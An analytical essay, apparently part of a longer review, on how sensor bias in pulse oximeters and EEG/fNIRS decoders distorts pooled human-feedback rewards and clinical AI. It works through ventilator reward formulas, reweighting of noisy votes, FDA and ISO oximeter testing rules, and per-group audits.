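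*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a shared reward together with a trust value for each rater. The value rises for a rater who usually agrees with the current reward and moves towards zero for one who chooses at random. If a rater consistently disagrees, the value becomes negative and the system reverses that person's choices. In simulations where reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed existing methods on four simulated control tasks when some raters were hostile.

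The method could go badly wrong in the 60–40 example. The pooled votes favour X, so the first estimate of the reward would probably favour X too. According to the decoder, the sixty people who prefer Y agree with this estimate only 45% of the time. The method would therefore give them slightly negative trust and count their votes as weak support for X. Hosseini and colleagues designed the method for raters who share one true reward, so this is a warning about using it elsewhere, not a flaw in their experiments.

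Other methods also treat disagreement as a sign of error, at least in part:

- *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability by comparison with a hidden "true preference", even on subjective topics.
- *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tries to capture what cultural minorities want, yet gives less weight to their choices the more strongly these conflict with a global model. It reasons that large disagreements are more likely to be mistakes.
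- *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) acknowledges that unusual labels can reflect either mistakes or personal taste, but aims to correct the "negative influence of minority preferences" on image generators.

This reasoning is sensible when most disagreement is error. With bodily signals, it could penalise someone twice, first because the sensor reads them badly and again because the system treats the result as unreliable.

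It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which explanation is right. If sixty people all prefer Y and the decoder is right 55% of the time, it records an average of 33 votes for Y and 27 for X. A perfect decoder would record the same totals if 33 of the sixty preferred Y and 27 preferred X.

To separate the two cases, developers need to know who gave each label. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses patterns of agreement between raters to handle both noise and differences in goals, and in a first demonstration it could identify minority viewpoints. According to the paper, public datasets typically don't both record who gave each label and have several people label the same item. Bodily sensors have one advantage here, because an electrode's impedance or the light reaching a detector gives some evidence of signal quality without reference to what the person prefers.

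Checks on signal quality or consistency would not detect a reading that is accurate but means something other than what it is taken to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in surveys. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to trace a group difference in pulse oximeter or EEG sensor error through to a trained policy. It is less clear whether such a study exists for wearables or facial signals.

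The closest work is about decisions by hospital staff. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses causal methods to study how differences in oximeter error between two racial groups affect who receives invasive ventilation. It does not study a policy that a machine learned from a reward.

This effect could appear in machine-learned ventilator settings. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) judges policies for choosing these settings by how much they raise SpO2. Using the change in each patient's reading would cancel a constant offset, but not the low gain expected for dark skin from the optics of LED devices. The same improvement in oxygen saturation would then produce a smaller reward in a patient with darker skin.

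Researchers could test the 60–40 example with existing EEG recordings. They would choose people whose decoders differ in accuracy, assign each person a preferred path for a simulated arm, and pool the decoded feedback into one reward. In one version, the people with more accurate decoders would be a minority who share a preference. In the other, the same preferences would be spread evenly across people with more and less accurate decoders. If the arm learned the minority's path only in the first version, unequal decoding would be the likely cause.

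## Biased readings in medical decisions and clinical AI

Hospitals already act on biased bodily readings, and those readings later become training data for medical AI. Suppose an oximeter shows 94% for a Black patient whose true saturation is 91%, an example from Stanford's *Pulse oximeter bias linked to gaps in care for Black patients*. The nurse sees no need for oxygen. The medical record stores the 94% and the decision not to treat, but not the 91%, because nobody ordered a blood test. Years later, developers train a model on thousands of such records. The model can then receive the wrong reading as an input, and if it learns from what staff did, it can also learn the decision not to treat as an example of good care.

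### Less care at the same reading

In *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results*, Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2025) examined how clinicians act on oximeter readings. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, covers 3.5 million emergency visits between 2014 and 2018 to 105 facilities of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for former soldiers. Black patients received less follow-up care than white patients with the same oximeter reading, including less supplemental oxygen.

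Black patients tend to have less oxygen in their blood than white patients with the same oximeter reading, so they should receive more follow-up care. If staff had acted on the reading alone, both groups would have received equal care, which would have been too little for the Black patients. The oximeter's bias can explain that shortfall, but not why Black patients received even less care than white patients. Something else must have contributed, such as differences in the patients' other symptoms or in how staff treated them. The study is strong evidence of a gap in care, but it does not measure how much of the gap an accurate oximeter would close.

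Its main advantage is that these emergency departments routinely take an oximeter reading from everyone on arrival, whereas most earlier studies could include only patients who also had an arterial blood test. Staff order that test more often for some groups than for others. *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex* (Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues, 2025) analysed 184,178 intensive care admissions at 161 US hospitals, of which only 35% included a test. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital and age, the odds of having one were 14% lower for Black patients and 19% lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and 7% lower for women than for men. Black patients also waited longer for their first test and had fewer repeat tests.

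How staff choose which patients to test could bias studies of paired readings in either direction. If staff test Black patients only when they look very ill, the tested patients will have unusually low oxygen and the oximeter will seem less accurate than it is. If staff trust a reassuring reading and skip the test, the data will leave out the worst errors.

### From a missed reading to a delayed treatment

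During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals used blood oxygen to decide who should get certain drugs. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* counts hospital patients as having an "unrecognized need for treatment" if their first blood test showed a saturation below 94% while the oximeter read 94% or more. These patients qualified for remdesivir and dexamethasone, but their oximeter readings were too high to show it. According to Medical Brief, Black patients were nearly 50% more likely than white patients to have an unrecognized need, and Hispanic patients were 18% more likely.

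All these patients had a blood test, so their doctors had a chance to notice the mistake. Most patients never have a fingertip reading checked against one. The result also shows only who appeared to qualify, not how long anyone waited. MedTech Dive reports that another study, in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, linked overestimated oxygen to a 4.5-hour delay in receiving supplemental oxygen and a drop of 3.1 percentage points in the probability of hospital admission. UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin* more cautiously describes a delay that the errors "could have" caused.

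*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* associates low oxygen that oximeters missed with organ dysfunction and death. This link is hard to interpret because low oxygen is often a sign of severe illness, so these patients might have had the same outcomes even if it had been caught. To show that missing it did harm, researchers would need to compare them with equally ill patients whose oximeters had detected their low oxygen.

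Gottlieb and colleagues studied about 3,000 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a difference in treatment passes through an intermediate step, here the oximeter's error. The average oximeter reading was 97.6% for Black patients and 96.7% for white patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Harvard Medical School describes the study as evidence that oximeter errors may be associated with disparities in care.

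Race can also be associated with treatment through many other measurements that staff take after admission, such as breathing rate and blood chemistry. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* criticises the earlier mediation analysis for leaving these out. In the paper's own data, omitting them could exaggerate the racial disparity or reverse its direction.

Zhang and colleagues instead ask what would happen to Black patients if their other measurements stayed the same but their oxygen measurements followed the pattern seen in white patients. They applied this to invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube, using two collections of hospital records:

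| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the share of Black patients ventilated (percentage points) | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| Effect on how long ventilation lasted (hours) | +2.3 | +7.4 |

The oxygen measurements hardly affected who was ventilated. The researchers suggest that staff may consider much more than saturation when deciding this. The effect on how long ventilation lasted is larger, but less certain than it seems. The reported range for MIMIC-IV, 6.9 to 7.9 hours, looks too narrow for fewer than 5,000 admissions, not all of which involved ventilation. It may describe the precision of an average over 500 resampled datasets rather than the uncertainty of the effect.

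The estimates also include any real difference in patients' oxygen, not just the oximeter's error, because the "oxygen measurements" are the SpO2, the SaO2 and the difference between them. The method gives the wrong answer if an unmeasured condition, perhaps an undiagnosed lung disease, affects both oxygen and the other measurements.

An experiment would need fewer assumptions. Researchers could randomly assign staff to see either the ordinary reading or one corrected against a recent blood test, then compare what the two groups do. None of these studies did that. They provide good evidence that the error makes some patients who qualify for treatment appear not to, but much weaker evidence about how much treatment it prevents.

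### Prediction models that use oximeter readings

The error leaves a detectable pattern in hospital records. *Bias in vital signs* describes models trained to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.72 when the saturation readings came from an oximeter and 0.60 when they came from an arterial line. Oximeters take readings far more often than staff draw blood, which might explain part of the difference.

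Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, tested how much the error affects predictions. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one received SaO2 and the other SpO2. The data were 163,396 pairs of measurements from 34,252 intensive care patients, with the two measurements in each pair taken within five minutes of each other. The models predicted death in hospital and two outcomes based on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems.

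When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model using blood values identified 63% of the patients who later died, while the model using oximeter values identified 59%. Because only one input differed, the comparison supports a causal claim about the model's predictions, but not about patients' health.

The way Martins and colleagues selected these cases nearly guaranteed the direction of this result. They chose cases in which the oximeter made the patients look healthier, so a model that used its readings should predict fewer deaths. That model was also more accurate overall in these cases, because most patients survived and it gave fewer false alarms. When the oximeter read too low, both differences reversed.

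For Asian patients, the models' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.55 with blood values (SaO2) to 0.51 with oximeter values (SpO2). For Black patients, the difference was not statistically significant. *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024) also found no significant difference between SaO2 and SpO2 in how evenly the models' predictions and errors were spread across racial groups.

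One reason may be that few patients had dangerously wrong readings. By the team's definition, 3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients had hidden low oxygen, so an average over either group mostly describes people without it. The models also received more than a dozen other measurements, including lactate, breathing rate and earlier SOFA scores, and some of these could indicate a patient's condition even when the oximeter did not. Oximeter errors might affect a model much more if it relied mainly on saturation.

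#### Severity scores and labels

Oximeter error can also enter a model through a severity score such as SOFA. The lung part of SOFA uses PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which normally requires a blood sample. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate PaO2 from oximeter readings. The neural network's root-mean-square error was 88.7 mmHg for Black patients and 84.6 mmHg for White patients, a difference of about 5%.

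Both errors are large compared with a healthy PaO2, which is roughly 75 to 100 mmHg. When blood is almost full of oxygen, the pressure can rise a lot with little change in saturation, so a reading of 99% is compatible with very different pressures. The figures do not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If they tend to be too high for patients with dark skin, a score based on them would rate these patients as healthier than they are.

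The outcome a model is trained to predict can matter more than one inaccurate input. Death is recorded correctly whatever the oximeter showed, but a record of who received oxygen reflects staff decisions. A model trained on the veterans' records to predict those decisions could learn to predict less oxygen for Black patients at the same reading, if its inputs revealed race. It would then score well on a test because it had copied the gap in care. Martins and colleagues cite a well-known example, in which an algorithm used in US hospitals referred fewer Black patients to special care than equally ill White patients because it was based on health costs rather than illness.

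*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues more generally that even a model that matches its labels perfectly may be inaccurate for a doctor's purpose. Doctors often want to know what would happen to a patient under a particular decision, such as giving no treatment, but the labels in a dataset record only what happened under the care the patient actually received.

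### When the oxygen reading is the reward

Some reinforcement learning systems for hospitals go further and use the oximeter reading as part of the reward. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, trained policies on hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis and settings for ventilators. The ventilator policy receives a reward at each step for keeping oxygen and blood pressure within set ranges. If the weight on oxygen is 1, that part of the reward is

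+1 if SpO2 is from 94% to 98%, and −0.5 otherwise

The policy also receives a large reward if the patient survives and an equally large penalty if the patient dies.

Nobody seems to have tested this reward with a biased oximeter, so the following is an inference from the formula. Martin and colleagues found a difference of 0.6 to 1.5 points between typical dark and light skin, so suppose the oximeter is accurate for one patient and reads one point high for another.

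| True saturation | Reward with an accurate oximeter | Reward with an oximeter that reads one point high |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 93% | −0.5 | +1 |
| 94–97% | +1 | +1 |
| 98% | +1 | −0.5 |

For the second patient, the whole target range has moved down by one point, so the policy earns the full reward at a true saturation of 93% but not at 98%.

Saturation fluctuates, so a policy guided by this part of the reward would aim for a reading of 96%, the middle of the range. The true saturation would then average 96% for the first patient and 95% for the second. If each patient's true saturation is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the first patient is below 94% 16% of the time and the second 31% of the time. The second patient is also above 98% less often, 7% of the time instead of 16%, which may be an advantage because too much oxygen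 can be harmful.

Both patients would have the same average oxygen reward, so a developer who compared rewards between groups would conclude that the policy treated both groups equally well.

This harm does not depend on how many patients in the training data have dark skin. The policy uses the oximeter reading to choose settings as well as to measure success, so it would keep the second patient's oxygen too low even if it had learned only from people with accurate readings. A nurse who adjusted the ventilator by hand to keep the reading at 96% would make the same mistake.

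In principle, the reward for survival could correct the error. If patients with dark skin died more often than others at the same reading, the policy could learn to aim for higher readings in them. But it would need inputs that distinguished these patients, and enough deaths in the data to detect the effect of a single percentage point.

#### Other ways to reward oxygen

Lee and colleagues reward the change in SpO2 over each four-hour step, but only if the reading is below 95% both before and after. A constant offset in the readings doesn't alter the measured change, but it can affect whether that change is rewarded. If a patient's true saturation rises from 93% to 94.5%, an accurate oximeter gives a reward of 1.5. An oximeter that reads one point high shows a rise from 94% to 95.5%, so the reward is zero. The system also subtracts a penalty when the ventilator supplies a high concentration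 of oxygen. If the improvement required that setting, the policy would receive a net penalty for helping a patient whose oximeter reads high.

Rewards of this general kind are still in use. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes a ventilation policy that also balances step-by-step changes in SpO2 against penalties for aggressive settings.

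A second measurement in the reward can limit the damage. *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics* (2024) gives equal weight to an SpO2 of 88% to 95% and a PaO2 of 75 to 95 mmHg (the PaO2 range for a 30-year-old woman). If the oximeter reads high while the patient's oxygen falls too far, the policy loses the PaO2 part of the reward. In a hospital, however, this check would work only as often as staff drew blood, and Matos and colleagues found that staff draw blood less often from Black patients.

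The middle of this SpO2 range is 91.5%, 4.5 points below the middle of Xu's, so the designers' choice of target can change a patient's oxygen far more than a typical oximeter offset does. But a developer can see the target in the code and argue about it, while the offset shifts the target for only some patients, without anyone choosing to.

Other systems mostly leave oximeter readings out of the reward. The policy in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) receives SpO2 as an input, but its reward depends on 90-day survival and changes in a modified severity score. Xu and colleagues use SOFA and lactate in their reward for treating sepsis. A biased reading could still misrepresent a patient's condition to such a policy, but it would be less likely to make a poor result look like a success. If a hospital estimated the lung part of SOFA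 from SpO2, though, the error would affect the reward through the score.

Researchers could test these inferences by training one policy on SpO2 and another on SaO2, as Martins and colleagues did with prediction models, but there are too few blood tests. The Martins dataset typically has two pairs of measurements per hospital stay, while Lee's policy makes up to 18 decisions over three days. A more practical test would be to simulate patients, add a known offset to some of their readings, and compare the resulting true oxygen levels.

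### Oxygen has a reference standard, but preference does not

Researchers can identify oximeter bias only by comparing the readings with a blood test, which measures oxygen independently and so shows the size and direction of the error in each group. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports that oximeters agreed acceptably with blood samples on average, but missed low oxygen in 18.9% of observations from people with dark skin and 6.6% from people with light skin.

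No equivalent test exists for a preference decoded from someone's body. Suppose an EEG decoder classifies Ruth's reaction to a robot's movement as dislike, but she says she liked it. The decoder may be wrong, she may be being polite, or she may have changed her mind. Developers could treat her answer as correct by definition, but then the decoder can at best reproduce what she would have told them anyway.

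The two ventilator patients show that a developer cannot detect a sensor's bias from a reward computed with that sensor. The same is true for robots, but while a developer in medicine can look for the error in blood tests or deaths, a robot that moves in a way someone dislikes may leave no evidence other than the sensor reading.

The oximeter results provide little evidence about the likely size or direction of errors in decoded preferences. The harm also arises differently. Nearly everyone on a ventilator needs enough oxygen, so a biased reading can harm a patient even though all the patients want the same thing, whereas unequal error in a pooled reward matters mainly when people disagree.

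The closest substitute for a blood test may be to give people a preference the researchers already know. Cui and colleagues did something like this by tying viewers' pay to the simulated taxi's earnings. A developer could use the same method to check whether a decoder works equally well on people with different skin, hair or ages. Manufacturers calibrate oximeters in a similar way, by lowering volunteers' oxygen to known levels, and their method has a similar weakness. Oximeters that work well on healthy volunteers can fail on patients with cold hands. Similarly, a decoder that detects when a person is about to lose money may not detect when a robot arm is too close to the person's face.

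## What better sensors, calibration and weighting can repair

Each way a sensor can mismeasure a person has at least a partial remedy, but no remedy works for all of them. A laser could remove much of the offset that skin pigment causes in an oximeter, but an EEG electrode that never touches the scalp needs a different fix. Even a perfect electrode can't show whether Owen wanted the robot to do what it did.

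| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Single-wavelength light in oximeters | Offset and low gain caused by pigment | Errors from weak blood flow |
| Better contact with the scalp | Lost and noisy brain recordings | Light that skin pigment absorbs |
| Testing rules | Gaps between groups that a pooled accuracy figure hides | Sensors outside the rules |
| Calibrating a decoder for each person | Offset, low gain, some differences in meaning | Noise, and mistakes in the labels |
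| Reweighting | Unequal influence caused by unequal decoder accuracy | People whom the decoder reads no better than chance |
| Asking people | Wrong interpretations of a reaction | People who can't or won't answer |

### Hair preparation and its cost in time

*Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research* presents an intake survey and a set of techniques for different hair types, both developed from interviews with hair professionals. The techniques include braiding cornrows around the planned sensor positions, parting hair with gels and clips, and pressing the sensors more firmly against the scalp. In tests with 16 Black participants (11 adults and five children), the signal improved by 44% on average, and most at the front of the head. The signal was still imperfect, but generally good enough to keep the participants in the dataset.

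A 44% improvement makes a channel usable only if it was already fairly close to the quality threshold. A channel at 80% of the threshold would rise to 115% and pass. But if hair absorbs 99% of the light and leaves a response one tenth the size of the noise, a 44% stronger response is still about one seventh of the noise. Matching the precision of a clear channel would then take about 27 hours of repetitions instead of 55. The 44% is an average, so some channels may have improved far more.

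Preparation also takes time, because researchers often clear hair from under each fNIRS sensor with a small tool. This can take up to 45 seconds per sensor, or 45 minutes for a cap with 60. *Customizable optode attachments to improve hair clearance timing and inclusiveness* (Crawford, Le and Bowden, 2024) describes a 3D-printed holder called the Mini Comb. When a researcher twists its cover, six comb-like legs slide outwards and push the hair aside. The team designed eight leg shapes, matched them to hair types on ten wigged mannequins, and then tested the holder on 15 people. It cut clearing time by nearly half, with about the same signal quality as the usual method.

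Part of that saving may come from the order of the test. The team cleared each person's hair with a plastic screwdriver before using the Mini Comb, so some hair may already have been out of the way. The signal was better when the legs suited the person's hair, so a laboratory would need several versions and someone who knows which to use.

The Mini Comb therefore mainly saves time and does less to recover lost signals. Saving time could still give researchers less reason to exclude people who are hard to record. If the comb halved a 45-minute fitting, it would save more than 37 hours in a study of 100 people.

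Broor and colleagues almost eliminated failed EEG contacts by anchoring electrodes in tightly coiled hair. Better contact helps fNIRS less, because skin pigment still absorbs light, but a more sensitive detector can recover many of the channels lost to that absorption.

### Testing rules for oximeters

Better hardware helps only if buyers can tell that it works on everyone. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

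Few manufacturers mentioned doing so. According to Sleep Review, Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins searched 767 public summaries of oximeters that the FDA had cleared for sale, looking for any of 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour.

| Period | Summaries | Summaries with at least one term |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

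The 25% measures disclosure more than testing, because a manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without saying so in the summary, and a summary that mentions race may describe an inadequate test. Still, three quarters of the recent summaries gave buyers no sign of such testing. "The big picture is that this is guidance, not requirements," Ferryman told MedTech Dive. She suggested that insurers could pay more for services that use equitable devices.

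In its January 2025 draft, the FDA asks for much more. A manufacturer should test at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 paired oximeter and blood readings, at saturations from 70% to 100%. At least a quarter of the participants should come from each of three bands of the Monk scale (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). The manufacturer should also measure ITA on the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. The root-mean-square error should be below 3 points. The average error should differ between any two bands by less than 1.5 points when saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points at lower saturations.

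The number of people matters because two people with the same skin tone can have different average errors. Suppose these averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In a test of two people with dark skin and eight with light skin, the gap between the groups has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8), or about 1.2 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 1.5 points. With 38 people in each skin-tone band, the standard error is about 0.34 points.

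Under the draft, manufacturers should also show statistically that the gap is below the 1.5-point limit. Under the same assumption, the measured gap would have to be below about 0.8 points (1.5 − 1.96 × 0.34).

Good devices can also fail small tests. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports laboratory tests of 34 oximeters, mainly in groups of 24 people. Twenty-one met the rules then expected from ISO, but only one met those expected from the FDA. More passed when the groups were larger, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the analysis included. With six people in each of the groups compared, the standard error in the example above would be about 0.87 points, so even a measured gap of zero could not rule out a true gap of 1.5 points or more.

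Eleven of the 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin over the whole range. A hospital may therefore be able to fix the problem quickly by choosing a different oximeter, although tests on such small groups could have failed to detect a gap in some of the other 23.

#### Status and scope

The FDA does not seem to have finalized the draft by early December 2026. The draft was only on the "under construction" list in the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. For fiscal 2027 it moved up to the second tier, which Taylor says consists of documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Even the final version would be a recommendation. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick and colleagues call the update a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines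 it.

ISO's international standard is further along. Its April 2026 edition requires more participants, a more even spread of skin pigmentation, more disclosure and a check for differential bias. *Towards achieving even distributions of participant skin tones* reports that the working group spent about two years comparing ways to measure pigment and preferred the individual typology angle (ITA), partly because it is highly standardised.

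Both documents leave large gaps. The FDA draft covers only oximeters intended for medical purposes, but most over-the-counter oximeters are not FDA-cleared (Undark, 2025). The FDA does not review products sold for wellness, sport or aviation before they go on sale. It has proposed a public list of medical oximeters that perform comparably across skin tones, which would at least help careful buyers.

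The draft also has a gap in its test for weak blood flow. It suggests using a simulator, though it notes that simulators are unsuitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft without testing anyone who has both dark skin and cold hands, the combination in which a Masimo device missed many cases of low oxygen.

Neither document covers EEG caps, fNIRS headbands or eye trackers, and the ISO standard excludes even oximeters intended for laboratory research. Developers who train a robot on bodily signals would have to adopt similar tests voluntarily.

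### Calibrating a decoder for each person

Some newer oximeters adjust to the patient. In June 2026, the FDA cleared one from Medtronic that uses characteristics of the patient's signal to interpret the light, according to the company's announcement, 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*. Another, ChromaSense, calibrates itself to each patient. In early tests on 50 people, its readings were within 1.4% of a reference oximeter at normal oxygen levels, according to HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones*. But pigment causes the least error at those levels, and the reference could have the same bias if it was an ordinary oximeter. A blood analyser would be a better reference.

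A reaction decoder can also adapt to its user. With an offset of −3, Owen's readings are 1 at the calm pass and 5 at the near miss, both below the fixed threshold of 6. If the developers train the decoder on a few of his recordings labelled "calm" and "alarmed", the threshold moves to about 3 and the decoder classifies both events correctly. The same training works for a gain of one half, where his readings are 2 and 4.

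Training cannot remove noise. If average readings of 4 and 8 each have a standard deviation of 4, the best threshold for telling them apart is still wrong about 31% of the time. Halving the gain without changing the noise raises the error rate to about 40%. Calibration also did little for new people in the Tufts experiments.

People whose signals are hardest to read also need the most labels. To show that a decoder beats guessing for one person, its measured accuracy should exceed 50% by about two standard errors. The number of labelled reactions this takes is

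4p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the decoder's true accuracy. At 72% accuracy, 17 reactions are enough. At 55%, it takes 396. With one event every ten seconds, that is about three minutes for the first person and 66 for the second.

The labels must also match what the viewer feels. If a developer labels every efficient movement "good", a decoder trained on a viewer who dislikes fast movements will learn to read her discomfort as approval. Her own answers would make better labels, but some of the people who might benefit most from a brain interface, such as people with advanced ALS, cannot easily give them.

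A calibration can go out of date too. If Owen starts taking a beta blocker, his old labelled recordings no longer show what his pulse does when he is alarmed.

### Restoring the weight of a noisy vote

When a decoder remains less accurate for some people, developers can give those people's votes more weight. In the earlier example, 60 people prefer option Y and the decoder reads them with 55% accuracy, while 40 prefer X and the decoder reads them with 72% accuracy. This difference in accuracy usually makes X win.

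Count each decoded vote as +1 for Y and −1 for X. As before, a vote decoded with accuracy p keeps only 2p − 1 of its weight on average, so the correction is

corrected vote = decoded vote / (2p − 1)

The 60 people who prefer Y cast 6.0 net votes for it on average, and dividing by 0.10 gives 60. The other 40 cast 17.6 net votes for X on average, and dividing by 0.44 gives 40. The expected margin is now 20 votes for Y, the same as with a perfect decoder.

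The cost is more noise, because dividing by a small number enlarges the random errors along with the signal. For one person,

variance of a corrected vote = 1 / (2p − 1)² − 1

This is 99 at 55% accuracy and about 4.17 at 72%. If everyone's errors are independent, the variance of the total is 60 × 99 + 40 × 4.17, or about 6,107, so its standard deviation is about 78. With one reaction per person, the margin of 20 is about a quarter of that standard deviation, and Y wins about 60% of the time. This is much better than the 13% without the correction, but still close to chance.

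Averaging n independent reactions from each person divides the standard deviation by √n. For the margin to be twice its standard deviation,

20 = 2 × 78 / √n

so √n is about 7.8 and n is about 61. Y then wins about 98% of the time, at a cost of some 6,100 reactions in all.

Almost all the noise comes from the 60 people with the weaker signals, so they should supply more of the data. Collecting about 68 reactions from each of them and 14 from each of the other 40 would give the same certainty with a quarter fewer reactions in total.

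The cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. The table changes only the decoder's accuracy for the 60 people who prefer Y.

| Accuracy for the 60 | Reactions needed from each of the 100 people |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5 |
| 60% | 16 |
| 55% | 61 |
| 52% | 376 |
| 51% | about 1,500 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

When p is 50%, 2p − 1 is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The decoder's output is then equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the person prefers, so it contains no information about that preference to recover, as in the poor fNIRS sessions in San Diego.

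#### What can go wrong

The 61 reactions must be independent. If a loose electrode gives one person's errors a correlation of just 0.05, then n reactions are worth only

n / (1 + 0.05 × (n − 1))

independent ones. This never exceeds 20, even after thousands of reactions. Y would still win about 87% of the time, but more data from the same sessions would hardly help. Refitting the sensor on different days might.

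The correction is also very sensitive to the estimate of p. If developers believe the decoder is right 58% of the time for the 60 people, when the true figure is 55%, they divide by 0.16 instead of 0.10. The 60 people then count as 37.5 votes, and X wins again. An estimate from 396 labelled reactions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a mistake of this size is quite likely for any one person. Estimating a single accuracy for the whole group would need far fewer labels from each member, but it assumes the decoder works about equally well for all of them.

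Wrong labels cause the opposite mistake. A decoder that is right 72% of the time, checked against labels that are right 80% of the time, will agree with them only about 63% of the time (0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2). That agreement rate implies a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.44, and dividing by 0.26 would count each person as nearly 1.7 people.

Developers could reduce the noise by capping the weights, so that no vote counts more than, say, five times, but this brings back some of the bias. In the example, a cap of five would give the 60 people only 30 votes, fewer than the other 40 people have.

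Reweighting can also compensate for exclusion, if the people who remain resemble those who are missing. In the earlier example based on San Diego, exclusions cut one group's share of the data from 46% to 26%, which turned 53% support for slow movement into 43%. Multiplying that group's votes by 46/26 and the others' by 54/74 restores the 53%. But group members whose hair lets the sensor work may differ from the rest, for example by being older, and reweighting would then substitute their preferences for those of the missing people.

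### Asking people directly

Many people could simply say what the decoded reactions are used to infer. If each of the 100 people answered one question, and 90% of the answers matched what they wanted, the same formulas would give a corrected margin of 20 votes with a standard deviation of 7.5. Those 100 answers would give a clearer result than the 6,100 decoded reactions.

The comparison slightly understates the value of bodily signals, which can arrive every few seconds without interrupting anyone. Nobody would want to press a button after each movement of a robot arm, but developers could ask people about a small random sample of movements and compare their answers with the decoder's output. Asking each of the 60 people seven questions would give 420 answers, enough to show that 55% accuracy is better than chance for the group as a whole.

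Asking people how they felt can also reveal failures that no signal-quality check can detect. If Owen's pulse rises and he says he enjoyed the near miss, the decoder has probably misinterpreted an accurate reading. When the answer and the decoder disagree, developers should find out why before deciding which to trust, because the answer can be wrong too. They should choose at random when to ask, since asking only when the decoder is uncertain would miss cases where it is confident but wrong.

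### An audit by group

Suppose 60 people in group A and 40 in group B come to a laboratory. The sensor fails on 20 people in group A and two in group B, and the decoder's accuracy for the rest is 55% and 72%. A useful audit would report all of this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who came | 60 | 40 |
| People with usable recordings | 40 | 38 |
| Decoder accuracy on usable recordings | 55% | 72% |
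| Share of the people who came | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the total influence | 19% | 81% |

Multiplying the number of usable recordings by 2p − 1 gives an influence of 4.0 for group A and 16.7 for group B. Reporting only the overall accuracy, 63%, would hide both the exclusions and the difference in influence.

The FDA draft is a good model for the first two rows. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to count missing readings and record the reason for each loss, such as a participant who dropped out or an invalid reading. An audit of a brain decoder could also record how long researchers spent on each fitting and who decided to stop. When reporting accuracy, it should list missed reactions and false alarms separately, because two groups with the same accuracy can have different offsets.

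Influence is harder to measure in a real system, where the reward may come from a neural network instead of a vote count. The most direct test is to change what people want and see how much the reward changes. Researchers could pay viewers when the robot takes the left path, then pay the same viewers when it takes the right one, and train a reward on each set of recordings. If switching the payments for group A changes the reward much less than switching them for an equally large group B, group A has less influence. The test would be expensive, and paid preferences may produce different reactions from real ones. Developers could run it on a small sample before using a system on the public.

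An audit also needs enough people in each group. If a group has only two participants, one loose cable could change its result from good to terrible, so the audit should report the uncertainty of every figure.

### The privacy objection

Such an audit requires information about skin tone, hair, age, health and perhaps medicines, stored alongside recordings of people's brains or pulses. A leak could reveal that someone takes an antipsychotic, and a company could use the same data to treat groups differently. Removing names offers little protection in a small study. If only one participant has very dark skin, anyone who knows she took part can identify her results.

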